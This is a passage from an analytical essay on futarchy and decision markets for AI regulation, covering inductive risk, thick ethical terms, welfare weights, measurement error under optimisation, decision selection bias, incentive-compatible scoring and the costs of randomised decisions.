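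Cowen does not spell that point out. The best case for it starts from two jobs that futarchy has to keep separate. Representatives must be able to write the formula for welfare before they know what each policy would do, and officials must be able to calculate the score later without deciding anything more about what is good. If these jobs can't be separated, officials and traders will end up making value judgments that voters were supposed to make, and voters will make others without the facts they need. The argument holds even if facts and values are different things, as long as nobody can do one job without doing some of the other.

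### How much evidence is enough

Scientists have long had a similar division of labour. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes an ideal under which social and moral values may influence which topics scientists study, but not how they assess the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued against this ideal in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

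Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, then scientists do not accept or reject them. He thought scientists can instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do.

Prediction markets fit Jeffrey's reply well, because a trader who buys at 26 cents has not accepted that the approval law will pass. Futarchy also accounts for the harm from mistakes. A 2% chance of a disaster lowers expected welfare by 2% of the welfare the disaster would destroy, so nobody has to decide whether 2% is enough to worry about.

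Rudner's problem also applies to Hanson's requirement that prices "clearly" favour a proposal. If the gap has to be four cents, a rule that traders expect to add 0.03 to welfare will fail. Hanson wants this margin because prices are noisy, but it also favours existing policy. It protects free release if developers can already release models freely, but protects an approval law from repeal if one is already in force. The right margin depends on whether adopting a bad rule is worse than missing a good one, which can't be determined from prices.

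Inductive risk also affects the data. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and the counts differed each time. The seven experts in 1990 used new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their count.

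A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection, while treating them all as malignant will impose needless costs on industry. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would reduce the problem if borderline growths were equally common in every group, but most occurred at the two higher doses, which also caused liver damage that the pathologists could see.

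Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error at once, but they are expensive. Douglas cites a figure of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers cannot detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so a dose that looks safe may cause cancer too rarely to show up.

Officials who scored an AI policy would face the same choices. Suppose the welfare measure subtracts points for every cyberattack that an AI model caused. In one year, investigators find 20 clear cases and 30 in which a model may have made little difference, so they could report anything from 20 to 50. If they usually dismiss borderline cases, traders will expect an approval rule to prevent fewer recorded attacks, and the rule's price will fall. The traders have forecast correctly, but the investigators' view of which mistake is worse has helped decide the policy.

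A legislature should tell investigators how to treat borderline cases, but it can do this only for the ambiguities it foresees. Douglas points out that some appear only once researchers have the evidence in front of them. Douglas also accepts that the argument has a limit, because values help decide how much evidence to ask for but are not evidence themselves, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. The objection applies mainly to the people who measure the outcome and set the margin, and it would not affect most of what traders do.

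### Words that describe and judge at once

A legislature might also want to subtract points when an AI companion app manipulates lonely users, or when someone uses AI to treat people cruelly. Words like "cruel" both describe an action and condemn it. Philosophers call them thick terms and contrast them with thin terms such as "right" and "bad", which evaluate but describe very little (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts*).

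The philosopher Hilary Putnam used thick terms to argue against a sharp line between facts and values. He devoted a book to the subject in 2002, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. R. M. Hare had defended the line. As Mises Wire recounts the dispute, Hare held that one can always split a mixed judgment into a description and an evaluation. "Cruel" would then mean something like "causes suffering on purpose", plus disapproval. Putnam answered that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. "Causes suffering on purpose" also fits a boxer and a strict physiotherapist, and it leaves out cruelty through indifference.

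Futarchy can work without settling this dispute, but someone still has to separate values from beliefs. Suppose a companion app begs its users to stay whenever they try to log off. Researchers can measure how many extra minutes the begging keeps people on the app, and everyone may accept the figure while still disagreeing about whether the app manipulates them. Lawmakers could define manipulation as any message that delays logging off by more than five minutes, but that definition would cover a reminder to save one's work and miss an app that makes people feel guilty the next morning.

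The alternative is to keep the word "manipulation" and have a panel apply it. That would probably match what voters care about more closely, but the panel would be making value judgments case by case, and traders would be predicting those judgments. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, gives a political example of the same difficulty. Socialists and libertarians both want people to be free from coercion, but they disagree about what coercion is. Both could vote for a measure that penalises coercion and expect it to lead to opposite policies.

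So even if Hare is right that the split is possible in principle, making it well takes moral judgment, and lawmakers would have to exercise that judgment before seeing the cases. This is a smaller problem for a term such as "deaths" than for "manipulation" or "loss of human control", but much of what people fear from AI falls under terms like the last two.

### Learning what to want

Writing the formula first is also hard because people often find out what they value by learning what they can have. Hanson partly agrees, saying in a passage that readers quote on Overcoming Bias that people have a good rough idea of what they value in most decisions and can learn more mainly by trying things and seeing how they feel. One reader objected that this works for private wants but not for political ones, which concern what is good for other people and can't be tried out in the same way.

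Suppose a formula written in 2027 gives employment a large weight because most voters think work makes life meaningful, and AI then halves the working week. People might discover that they had valued work for the income and companionship, which they can get elsewhere, or that they miss the work more than they expected. Either way, they would have learned about their values from facts that nobody had in 2027. Hanson suggests that values may change more slowly than beliefs about policy and take less expertise to judge, so the democratic half of futarchy could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures. That seems plausible for roads and tariffs, but less so for a technology that keeps offering people choices they have never faced.

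Voters also state values that are partly beliefs about how to get something else. Suppose representatives add 0.03 to the score for keeping humans in control of AI systems, but they want human control only because they expect it to prevent accidents, which the formula already counts. If an approval rule prevents accidents worth 0.03 and also earns the bonus, the score rises by 0.06 for a benefit of 0.03. To avoid counting the same benefit twice, representatives have to think about causes when they write the formula, asking why they want human control and whether it really prevents accidents.

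Hanson's design can accommodate some of this learning through amendments and the veto markets. But traders in the veto markets are predicting what people will come to value, so the design separates values from beliefs less neatly than the slogan implies.

### What a welfare measure for AI would have to settle

Some value judgments are explicit numbers in the formula, such as the discount rate, which Hanson puts at a few percent a year. A harm a hundred years from now counts for about 5% of the same harm today at a 3% rate, but about 37% at a 1% rate, or about seven times as much. For a policy whose main benefit is to lower long-term risks from AI, the choice of rate may determine whether it is judged worthwhile.

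Representatives would also have to say whose welfare counts. Hanson's illustrative weights of 10% for anyone anywhere and 50% for allies and possible children leave out AI systems, which some people think could one day be sentient. A weight of zero would ignore their welfare. A weight of 1% for each running copy would make a million copies count as much as 10,000 citizens, and a company could then raise national welfare by starting more copies, provided their lives went well. Counting each model once would avoid that, but would give a million suffering copies the same weight as one.

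The table shows how much such a weight can matter. It compares two invented policies (free release of advanced models and an approval rule) and assumes that every trader accepts the same forecasts. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Free release | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income gained at home | 400 | 300 |
| Expected harm at home | 40 | 20 |
| Expected harm abroad | 200 | 60 |
| Score if harm abroad counts at 10% | 340 | 274 |
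| Score if harm abroad counts in full | 160 | 220 |

Free release comes out $66 billion ahead if harm abroad is weighted at 10%, but the approval rule comes out $60 billion ahead if that harm gets full weight. The order changes at a weight of about 57%, so even Hanson's figure for allies would leave free release slightly ahead. Better forecasting is unlikely to matter as much as the choice of weight. At a weight of 10%, free release would have to cause $860 billion of harm abroad, more than four times the forecast, for the approval rule to match it.

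The example partly supports Hanson, because the forecasts stay fixed while the values change, which is the separation he wants. But it also shows how a legislature could choose a policy without appearing to. Courts might strike down a term that rewarded approval rules by name, but they could hardly object to a weight of 60% for foreigners, even if the representatives who voted for it had seen the forecasts and knew exactly which weight would change the chosen policy.

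Attitudes to inequality and risk are harder to see, because both depend on the shape of the formula. Suppose fast AI development gives a country with an income of 100 an even chance of moving to either 144 or 64. The average is 104, so the gamble scores higher than the status quo if the measure is income itself. With Hanson's square root, the gamble scores an average of (12 + 8) / 2 = 10, the same as the status quo. With a logarithm, which bends more sharply, the gamble scores the same as a certain income of 96, which is below the status quo.

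If the formula applies the same curve to the incomes of separate groups, the curve also sets how much inequality a country will accept. Citizens may well want to share the gains from AI equally but still be willing to gamble on a large increase in wealth, or they may accept inequality but want to avoid the gamble. They would need a more complicated formula to express either combination.

Traders' attitudes to risk can also affect the result. Investors value an extra dollar less when markets are booming and they are already rich. Hanson notes that asset prices therefore give booms less weight than their probability warrants, and that the welfare measure and the asset used for payment should ideally correct for this. Without a correction, a policy whose benefits come mainly if AI makes investors rich would look worse than traders believe it is.

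### Why optimising a measure magnifies its errors

Even a carefully written formula will differ from real welfare, and choosing policies by the formula makes the difference larger. Suppose each proposal's measured effect is its real effect plus an error. Suppose also that, across many proposals, the real effects and errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. On average, half of any measured gain is then error, so a proposal that raises the score by 0.04 raises welfare by 0.02. If the bell curve for errors is twice as wide as the one for real effects, four-fifths of the measured gain is error on average, and the same proposal raises welfare by 0.008.

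The score's error would average zero if policies were picked at random, but searching for the highest score finds proposals whose scores greatly overstate their benefits as well as proposals with large real benefits. Traders have no reason to subtract the error, because the exchange pays them according to the score.

People can also deliberately look for errors in the score, because they would earn a reward if their proposal passed. If the score depends on publicly reported AI accidents, courts would probably strike down a policy that kept the reports secret, but they might miss one that moves risky systems from public use into companies, where outsiders never hear about accidents. Hanson gives the proverbial example of a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of the nails it made, and so produced a few enormous ones.

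Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, considers measuring success with a happiness survey instead of GDP. If policy depended on the answers, people who opposed the government might claim to be unhappy to make it look bad. The post mentions that Joe Bafumi had already found such political patterns in what people say about their personal finances.

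Hanson replies that any government that learns from crude statistics risks amplifying the errors in them. That is true, but a legislature can reject a plainly bad bill even if it would raise GDP. Futarchy's basic rule would pass the bill unless traders expected representatives to fix the formula within the veto period, so errors in the measure would matter more under futarchy.

A related worry is that a government would neglect whatever is hard to measure. Schools that pay teachers by test scores may get less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a flat salary can be better. Hanson thinks the comparison between teachers and traders fails. Teachers dislike having their pay depend on a noisy measure, and schools can't see all of teachers' effort. Traders care much less about risk and make no hidden effort that affects the outcome. He concludes that a welfare measure can include everything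 that matters substantially, however noisy the best measure of it is.

He is right about noise. Suppose a panel rates how much say people have over the AI systems that affect them, and its rating is often wrong by 20 points but equally often too high and too low. The errors cancel in the expected score, so the price gap between two policies stays the same. Leaving the rating out would be worse, because that would give it no weight at all. But his reply doesn't address errors that policies can push in one direction, as when companies learn to impress the panel. The teacher is also more like the official or company that carries out the policy. Their effort is hidden, and if a policy rewards them for measured results, they will neglect the rest.

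Hanson's other reply is to revise the formula gradually, case by case, which is probably how any sensible legislature would do it. This reply concedes part of Cowen's argument, because representatives would learn what they value by judging particular policies in light of their predicted effects.

Hanson responds in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* to the complaint that no formula can match such judgments. He argues that writing values down may neglect details but may also smooth out mistakes. In a later post, he compares this to fitting a curve through scattered points. The more error in each judgment, the simpler the curve should be, since a complicated one would copy the errors. If representatives give foreigners a weight of 5% in one case and 80% in another for no reason they can explain, a single number may well express their values better than either decision.

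The comparison is good, but it also shows the method's weaknesses. Smoothing removes scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes in the same direction, such as ignoring a group that has no vote. A curve is also most reliable near the points used to draw it. Representatives have made many judgments about roads, taxes and hospitals, but very few about the welfare of software or the loss of human control, so a formula that fits the old cases could be badly wrong on the new ones.

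### How value judgments disappear into a price

A market's estimate that an approval rule would raise welfare by 0.04 depends on a discount rate, the weight given to foreigners' welfare, an attitude to risk and the habits of the officials who count attacks. Someone who sees only the price will notice none of this. *Prediction Laundering* (Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how something similar happens on Polymarket. Its title adapts the philosopher John MacFarlane's idea of knowledge laundering, in which a claim that met only a low standard of evidence for one person reaches the next as an established fact.

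Their study lasted four months. The researchers first observed Polymarket and discussions of it on X, Reddit and Discord, and used public blockchain records to follow people making very large trades. They then held individual sessions with 27 people, who thought aloud while looking at real markets, answered interview questions, and reacted to material from the first stage, such as comment threads and screenshots of large bets. Participants did not have to risk money. Ten had advanced training in computing, economics or data analysis, and 17 came from other fields, such as the arts, education and healthcare. Ten of the 27 were new to cryptocurrency. The researchers recruited through professional and academic networks, then sought out people with moral or religious objections to betting on events.

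Rohanifar and colleagues divide the process into four stages. In the first, before anyone trades, Polymarket's staff decide which questions to list. Users can suggest questions, but one participant said staff would reject "Will the new iPhone be a success?" as too vague. Words like "success" both describe and evaluate, so the questions that get listed are those someone has already restated in terms of something countable.

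Trading then combines people's motives into one percentage. One participant said they would bet against their own candidate to soften the blow if the candidate lost, and complained that others would read the bet as a prediction. Another said that 72% feels like the truth even though it comes from guesses and incentives. In the third stage, the website's simple display hides how much of a price may come from a few rich traders, and only people with technical knowledge can trace them.

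In the last stage, resolution, traders argue on Discord over what happened, and people can put up $750 to propose or challenge an answer. Holders of a separate token may then vote on it. Afterwards the main page shows only "Yes" or "No". A participant who felt uneasy about bets on deaths in war said the charts make it feel like solving a puzzle.

These interviews are good evidence that people can give a price more authority than they think it deserves, but weaker evidence about prices themselves. The sample was small and excluded people who see these numbers only in the news, and all but one participant had been to university. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much hedging or large bets distort prices. Some complaints also fault the market for not measuring popularity, but a contract on an election is supposed to estimate who will win.

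The choice of question and the resolution are the most important stages for futarchy, because someone decides at these stages what counts as success or harm. Rohanifar and colleagues recommend that platforms attach a record of disputes to each result, show when a few traders dominate a market, and let people label bets as hedges. A record of disputes would be easy to provide and would help with borderline AI incidents. Labels are less promising, since traders can mislabel bets to mislead others.

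A government could go further and publish separate forecasts for each part of welfare, alongside the weights. Readers of the table above could then see that the choice between free release and the approval rule depends on whether harm to a foreigner counts for more or less than 57% of the same harm to a citizen, and could argue about that weight. This would be harder with a nonlinear formula. If the formula used the square root of income, for example, forecasters would have to estimate the probability of each possible income and not only the mean, because the square root of average income is not the average of the square roots.

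## When conditional prices mislead about a policy's effects

Even if citizens agree on every weight in the welfare measure and traders forecast it well, a pair of conditional markets can favour the wrong policy. Each price estimates how the country will fare if the government adopts a given policy, and that estimate may partly reflect the government's reasons for adopting it as well as the policy's effects.

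Here is the approval rule again, with simpler numbers. Advanced AI models are either dangerous or safe, and traders think the two are equally likely. The table gives the country's welfare score in each case.

| | Models are dangerous | Models are safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Without the rule | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The rule prevents a lot of harm if the models are dangerous and causes a little delay if they are safe. A government that knows only what the traders know should adopt it.

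Now suppose officials have private test results that lead them to adopt the rule 90% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% if they are safe. Bets in the first market count only if the rule is adopted, so traders there have to consider what adoption would reveal. Adoption would mean a 90% chance that the models are dangerous, so the contract is worth 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.528. In the second market, rejection would mean a 90% chance that the models are safe, so the contract is worth 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.76. Anyone who took the price gap as the rule's effect would think the rule lowers welfare by 0.232, when on average it raises welfare by 0.04.

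The traders have priced the contracts correctly. Someone who paid 0.64 for the first contract, because the rule would achieve that welfare on average, would lose 0.112 per contract. The officials are also choosing well, since they mostly adopt the rule when the country needs it, and average welfare is 0.644. If a legislature banned the rule because of these prices, average welfare would fall to 0.60.

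Statisticians distinguish between what to expect after learning that something happened and what to expect after making it happen. People who called an ambulance today are more likely to die this week than people who did not, but that is no reason to avoid calling one. In Hanson's notation, the price estimates E[W|N], which is 0.528 here. The decision should instead depend on E[W|do(N)], which is 0.64, where "do" means imposing the policy regardless of what would otherwise have led to it.

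Officials need very little private information to cause this reversal. If they adopted the rule 56% of the time when models were dangerous and 44% of the time when they were safe, the two prices would be about equal. Any stronger link between danger and adoption would make the price conditional on the rule the lower one, because danger changes welfare by up to 0.40, ten times the rule's average effect. Most laws affect welfare much less than the circumstances in which governments pass them, so even weak evidence about those circumstances can change the prices more than the law's effect does. With AI, the error would probably make cautious policies look worse than they are, because governments tend to tighten rules after alarming tests or accidents.

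Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. He lists it among potential problems in the slides for his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a LessWrong post, showed that it can arise even when everyone has the same information. In its example, Americans ask a market whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the choice of president makes no difference in any of them, so imposing either candidate gives a 2/7 chance of attack. But Clinton happens to win more often in the states where Kim Jong Un stays in power, so the chance is 1/3 given that she wins and 1/4 given that Bush does.

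One remedy is to run separate markets for each possible cause. Traders could bet on welfare with and without the rule if the tests find danger, and again if they don't. Analysts could then average the estimates, weighting each by the probability of that finding, which would give the correct 0.64 and 0.60. But *Prediction Markets are Confounded* points out that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of causes. Ten yes-or-no causes would produce 1,024 combinations, each needing one market for each option. Traders would also first have to agree on what the causes are.

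### Whether a binding market removes the problem

Hanson's main answer is to let the market decide. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that prices don't reflect. If the law required the government to choose the option with the higher price, the officials' test results could not affect the choice, so adoption would not be evidence about danger. The prices would then be 0.64 with the rule and 0.60 without it, and the rule would pass.

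But this would waste the test results, and average welfare would be 0.64, below the 0.644 that the officials achieved without a market. Hanson also suggests ways to use the results. Officials could publish them before anyone reads the prices, or people with access to them could trade. If the results were conclusive and public, the prices would be 0.50 against 0.40 when models were dangerous and 0.78 against 0.80 when they were safe. The government would choose correctly in both cases, for an average of 0.65. But officials may be unable to publish results that show how to misuse a model, and officials who trade on secret results may come to care more about their bets than about the decision. Hanson also wants the government to announce just beforehand when it will decide, so that traders need not worry about news that arrives later.

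The blogger Dynomight, a critic of futarchy, rejects the premise that a decision reveals nothing new when a market's price determines it. Suppose someone thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the organisers will flip the coin only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents, and will otherwise refund everyone. That person should offer more than 40 cents, because the bet will count only if other traders have found reasons to think heads is more likely.

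This reasoning weakens as the price nears 50 cents. A trader whose own purchase would cause the flip can't treat the flip as evidence of what other people know. So the example shows that prices can overstate the value of options that will probably lose, not that the wrong option will win.

In a second example from Dynomight, the coin that is less likely to land heads has the higher price. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of being the kind that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being the kind that always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, and will reveal which kind B is a day before trading ends. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, so A will be flipped and B's buyers will get their money back. If B always lands heads, its buyers will win. B is therefore worth almost $1 before the announcement,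 although its chance of landing heads is only 59%.

Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts that Bolton Bailey tried this with real participants, who bid B far above A even though everyone knew the odds. The prices were correct by the time trading ended, so the market would have chosen well. Dynomight then changed the rules so that this correction might not come in time. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30, and they end trading if it is 1 and reveal the truth about B if it is 2.

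There is an equal chance that trading ends first or that the truth about coin B comes out first. Suppose B is ahead until one of these happens. A bet on B then counts if trading ends first, or if the truth comes out first and B is the heads kind. The chance that it counts is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the chance that it counts and wins is 0.59. A fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents, which keeps B ahead, so the organisers will flip the worse coin if trading ends first. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic a trick coin with a 43% chance of being the heads kind would still be priced above coin A.

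Hanson accepts that the prices are badly biased in both cases, but he denies that a real government would have to make decisions this way. The bias arises only when traders set a price, then news arrives, and then someone decides. If a government doesn't know when it will want to decide, he would hold a new market just before each possible date that includes waiting as a third option. For the approval rule, traders would compare adopting it now, rejecting it now, and waiting another month for test results. Conclusive results would raise expected welfare from 0.64 to 0.65, so waiting is worth it only if a month without the rule lowers welfare by less than 0.01.

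Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as the exchange refunds bets when an option's final price is too low. Imagine two traders who both think there is an even chance that the market will approve the rule, and that welfare will be 0.66 if it does. If the government imposed the rule after the market had rejected it, one trader would expect welfare of 0.62 and the other 0.40. Their estimates of the rule's average effect therefore differ, at 0.64 and 0.53. But they disagree only about cases in which their bets would be refunded, so they expect the same profit from any bet and will bid the same amount, however the payout depends on the purchase price, the final price and the outcome.

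The proof shows that no payout formula can always get people to bid their beliefs about a policy's effects. It doesn't imply that a market will usually choose badly. These traders agree about how the rule would do in the cases where the market approves it. Traders who expected to learn nothing from the final price would also have no reason to give different estimates for approval and rejection.

### Whether traders' beliefs can distort a binding market

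Another objection to futarchy is that traders can learn something new from the decision when a binding market closes, though Hanson assumes they can't. Each trader knows only a little about the state of the country, so the decision gives them information about what everyone else knows. One critic's example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. If traders think a market would approve the bull only in good times, they will expect high welfare given approval, even if they all think the bull is a waste of money.

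Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, with welfare of 0.80 and 0.40, and the bull would lower welfare by 0.01 in either case. If traders expect approval in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, the contract conditional on approval is worth 0.63 and the one conditional on rejection is worth 0.56. A trader who priced the approval contract at its causal value of 0.59 would lose money on average, because its bets count only if the bull is approved, which is more likely in good times. Traders' belief that approval is more likely in good times might have no basis except that they share it. The same mechanism could cause a good emergency measure, such as an AI safety rule, to be rejected if traders took its approval as confirmation of a crisis.

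The critic's claim that such beliefs could last because nobody can profit by betting against them seems too strong. If traders could already tell from the prices that times were good, they would learn nothing new from approval, and the contract would be worth 0.79 with the bull and 0.80 without it. A rich trader could then buy contracts in the second market until rejection won, and would profit on every one bought for less than 0.80. But a trader with too little money to change the decision would only get a refund, so the mistake could survive in a small market. How often this would happen depends on how much of what traders know is reflected in the price when the market closes. Hanson says theory can't fully settle such questions and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

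### When an honest trader earns nothing

Decision markets can also reward a trader for causing a bad choice. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can happen even if the trader knows all the facts and doesn't care which option is chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites their result as a reason using markets to make decisions still appears hard.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market's forecasts. These are currently 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays experts according to how much they improve on the previous forecast, and cancels payments for the option the company doesn't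 choose.

If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. But if the expert also lies and puts wind at zero, the company will choose solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment. The expert can then expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast (twice the square of the gap, or 2 × (1/3)², as with the Brier score).

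The cause is again that nobody can check a forecast about an option the company doesn't take. Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring formula can make honesty each expert's best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company would never choose solar after a certain final forecast. Two experts who disagreed only about solar would then expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring formula could reward each of them most for telling the truth.

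If every option has some chance of being chosen, the market can reward honest forecasts by dividing each payment by the chance of the option that was drawn. Suppose the company chooses wind with a 90% chance and solar with a 10% chance. The expert's payment for correcting the solar forecast is ten times as large, but the expert receives it only a tenth of the time, so it is still worth 2/9 on average. That average is the same whatever chance the company gives solar, so the expert can't raise it by giving a falsely low forecast for wind, and would lose 0.32 on average by doing so.

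Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to those less likely to be graded.

According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, as long as they trust that no option's chance is zero. The result assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and consider only the profit from their current forecast. A trader who plans to trade again might mislead others first and profit later by correcting them.

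### What randomising would cost

The LessWrong post *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* uses randomness differently, arguing that bets don't have to depend on the same decision that the prices inform. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome.) In the post's scheme, the exchange cancels all bets 99.9% of the time, and the government uses the prices however it likes. In the other 0.1% of cases, the government picks an option at random and the bets count. Traders then have to estimate only what would happen if the policy were chosen at random, so the officials' private information no longer matters.

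Dynomight had already proposed a similar scheme with a twenty-sided die, so the two sides agree on more than the post's title suggests. Both think that an ordinary conditional market doesn't measure causal effects and that a randomised one can, but they disagree about whether the drawbacks of randomising are small enough to accept.

The bets must count only in the random cases, or the payments must be adjusted as Chen and colleagues suggest. If the officials with private test results instead decided by coin flip 5% of the time and every bet still counted, the prices for the approval rule would move only from 0.528 and 0.76 to about 0.534 and 0.752.

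In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less disruptive version, randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise have passed. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In the approval example, they would. When officials want the rule, models are dangerous 90% of the time, so welfare after a random rejection would average 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. Welfare with the rule in those cases is 0.528, so the comparison correctly shows that the rule raises welfare by 0.088 when officials want it. If the bets counted all rejections, the price for welfare without the rule would be about 0.745, and the rule would still look harmful.

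Randomising lowers welfare whenever chance picks the worse option, and reducing the chance of that requires larger payments. The next table assumes that traders know only the averages of 0.64 and 0.60, that the difference of 0.04 is worth $40 billion, and that there is only a small chance the government does not adopt the rule.

| Chance of leaving out the rule | Expected loss of welfare | Expected loss in money | Payments if chance leaves it out |
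|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002 | $2 billion | 20 times the usual |
| 1% | 0.0004 | $400 million | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.00004 | $40 million | 1,000 times |

Even a 5% chance of rejecting the rule reduces its expected value by only a twentieth. That loss is worth accepting if the government would have rejected the rule without a market.

The sponsor must be able to cover the payments, which limits how small the chance can be. An earlier paper by the same group, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, calculates the smallest affordable chance by dividing the most the market could owe traders in an ordinary case by the sponsor's budget. If the market could owe $1 million and the budget is $50 million, the limit is 2%. A 0.1% chance would require a budget of $1 billion. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also warns that small chances make rewards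 highly variable. Traders' losses grow with their gains, so someone who would normally risk $100 might have to be able to lose $100,000.

*no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* argues that insurance can cover the large sums needed. A sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 attracting traders would have to offer $10 million, because the bets count only one time in a thousand. An insurer with many such clients could provide the $10 million for about $10,010. Readers of the post objected that traders' money would be tied up in bets that almost never count instead of earning interest. One reply suggested opening 1,000 markets at once and announcing that only one, picked at random, will count, so that traders could use the same money in all of them. Another reader worried that someone who tried to distort a price would usually get a refund, which matters a great deal if a company stands to gain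 from the decision.

### Could a government randomise over AI safety rules?

A company that makes a thousand similar decisions could adopt such a scheme, but a legislature will vote on an approval law for AI perhaps once in several years, so it has no large set of comparable decisions. If chance goes against the law, the whole country bears the result.

The lottery also has to take place after traders have made their forecasts. Doctors run randomised trials when they don't know which treatment is better, but the government would know which policy traders expected to work better and would sometimes have to do the opposite. Suppose free release carried a 10% chance of an accident that killed 100,000 people, and the approval rule would prevent it. A 1% chance of not adopting the rule would then cause 100 deaths on average, to keep the forecasts reliable. Few politicians could defend that after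 an accident, even if the forecasts saved more lives overall.

Traders would also doubt that the government would carry out a dangerous option if the random draw selected it. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An AI regulator would be under much more pressure than that manager to draw again. If traders expected a second draw, they would stop caring whether forecasts for the dangerous option were accurate, and the original problem would return.

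A government could give terrible options a smaller chance of being chosen than the others, as a reader of the LessWrong post suggested, provided it set the chances without looking at the prices. But a very small chance brings back the huge payments, and an option with no chance gets no reliable forecast. Hanson advises favouring random rejection because skipping a change is cheaper than making one, but this may not suit AI, where leaving out a safety rule can be more dangerous than adopting it.

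Randomising smaller decisions is more realistic, especially if the random choice can only add caution. A regulator that reviews some models before release and exempts others could send one in fifty of the exempt models for review anyway. If the figures in the first table held for each model, reviewing a safe one would make the outcome worse by 0.02, while exempting a dangerous one would make it worse by 0.10. Bets that counted only for models entered in this draw, with payouts adjusted for the odds of selection, would give unbiased estimates of what review does for models that look safe. They would not show what happens when dangerous models skip review, or how developers behave once a law requires review of every model, though these effects are a large part of what a legislature needs to know.

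The government could also avoid randomising by asking one expert which option to choose. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can pay the expert a share of the result and follow the recommendation. For example, if the expert will receive $1 million times the welfare score, and expects a score of 0.64 with the rule and 0.60 without it, recommending the rule would earn them $40,000 more on average. But this method uses only one person's knowledge, and an AI company could easily offer that person more than $40,000 to recommend against the rule. Chen and colleagues left open how to divide the credit among several experts.

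*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes that the crowd forecast a proxy for the outcome, so that the decision maker can always choose the option with the best forecast. This works only if someone can observe the proxy for every option, including those the government rejects. No one can observe national welfare under a rejected law, but a panel's later assessment of both options could serve as the proxy.

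## Paying bets by a later human verdict

Traders could also bet on how a panel will later assess a moral claim, such as the claim that it is wrong to train an AI system that may be sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain). An exchange can't settle a contract on the claim itself the way it settles one on an election.

People who disagree about who should win an election still agree beforehand on what counts as winning. Officials count the votes after a known date, and the winner takes office even if most people think the other candidate deserved it. The claim about sentient AI has no such agreed test. Two people could agree on how a company trained its model, how the model behaved and how likely it was to be sentient, and still disagree about whether the company did wrong, because they differ on how much risk of causing suffering is acceptable. Even proof that the model felt nothing would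 not settle their disagreement. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, and one could say the same of a company that took a 20% chance of creating something that suffers.

The exchange can get around this by paying according to what somebody later concludes. A contract might pay $1 if a named philosopher, a citizens' jury or a majority in a 2040 survey says such training was wrong. The exchange then only has to find out what they said.

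### Disputes over ordinary words

Prediction markets already rely on human verdicts for questions that look purely factual. On Polymarket, people vote on disputed answers using tokens issued by a separate organisation, UMA, and those with more tokens get more votes.

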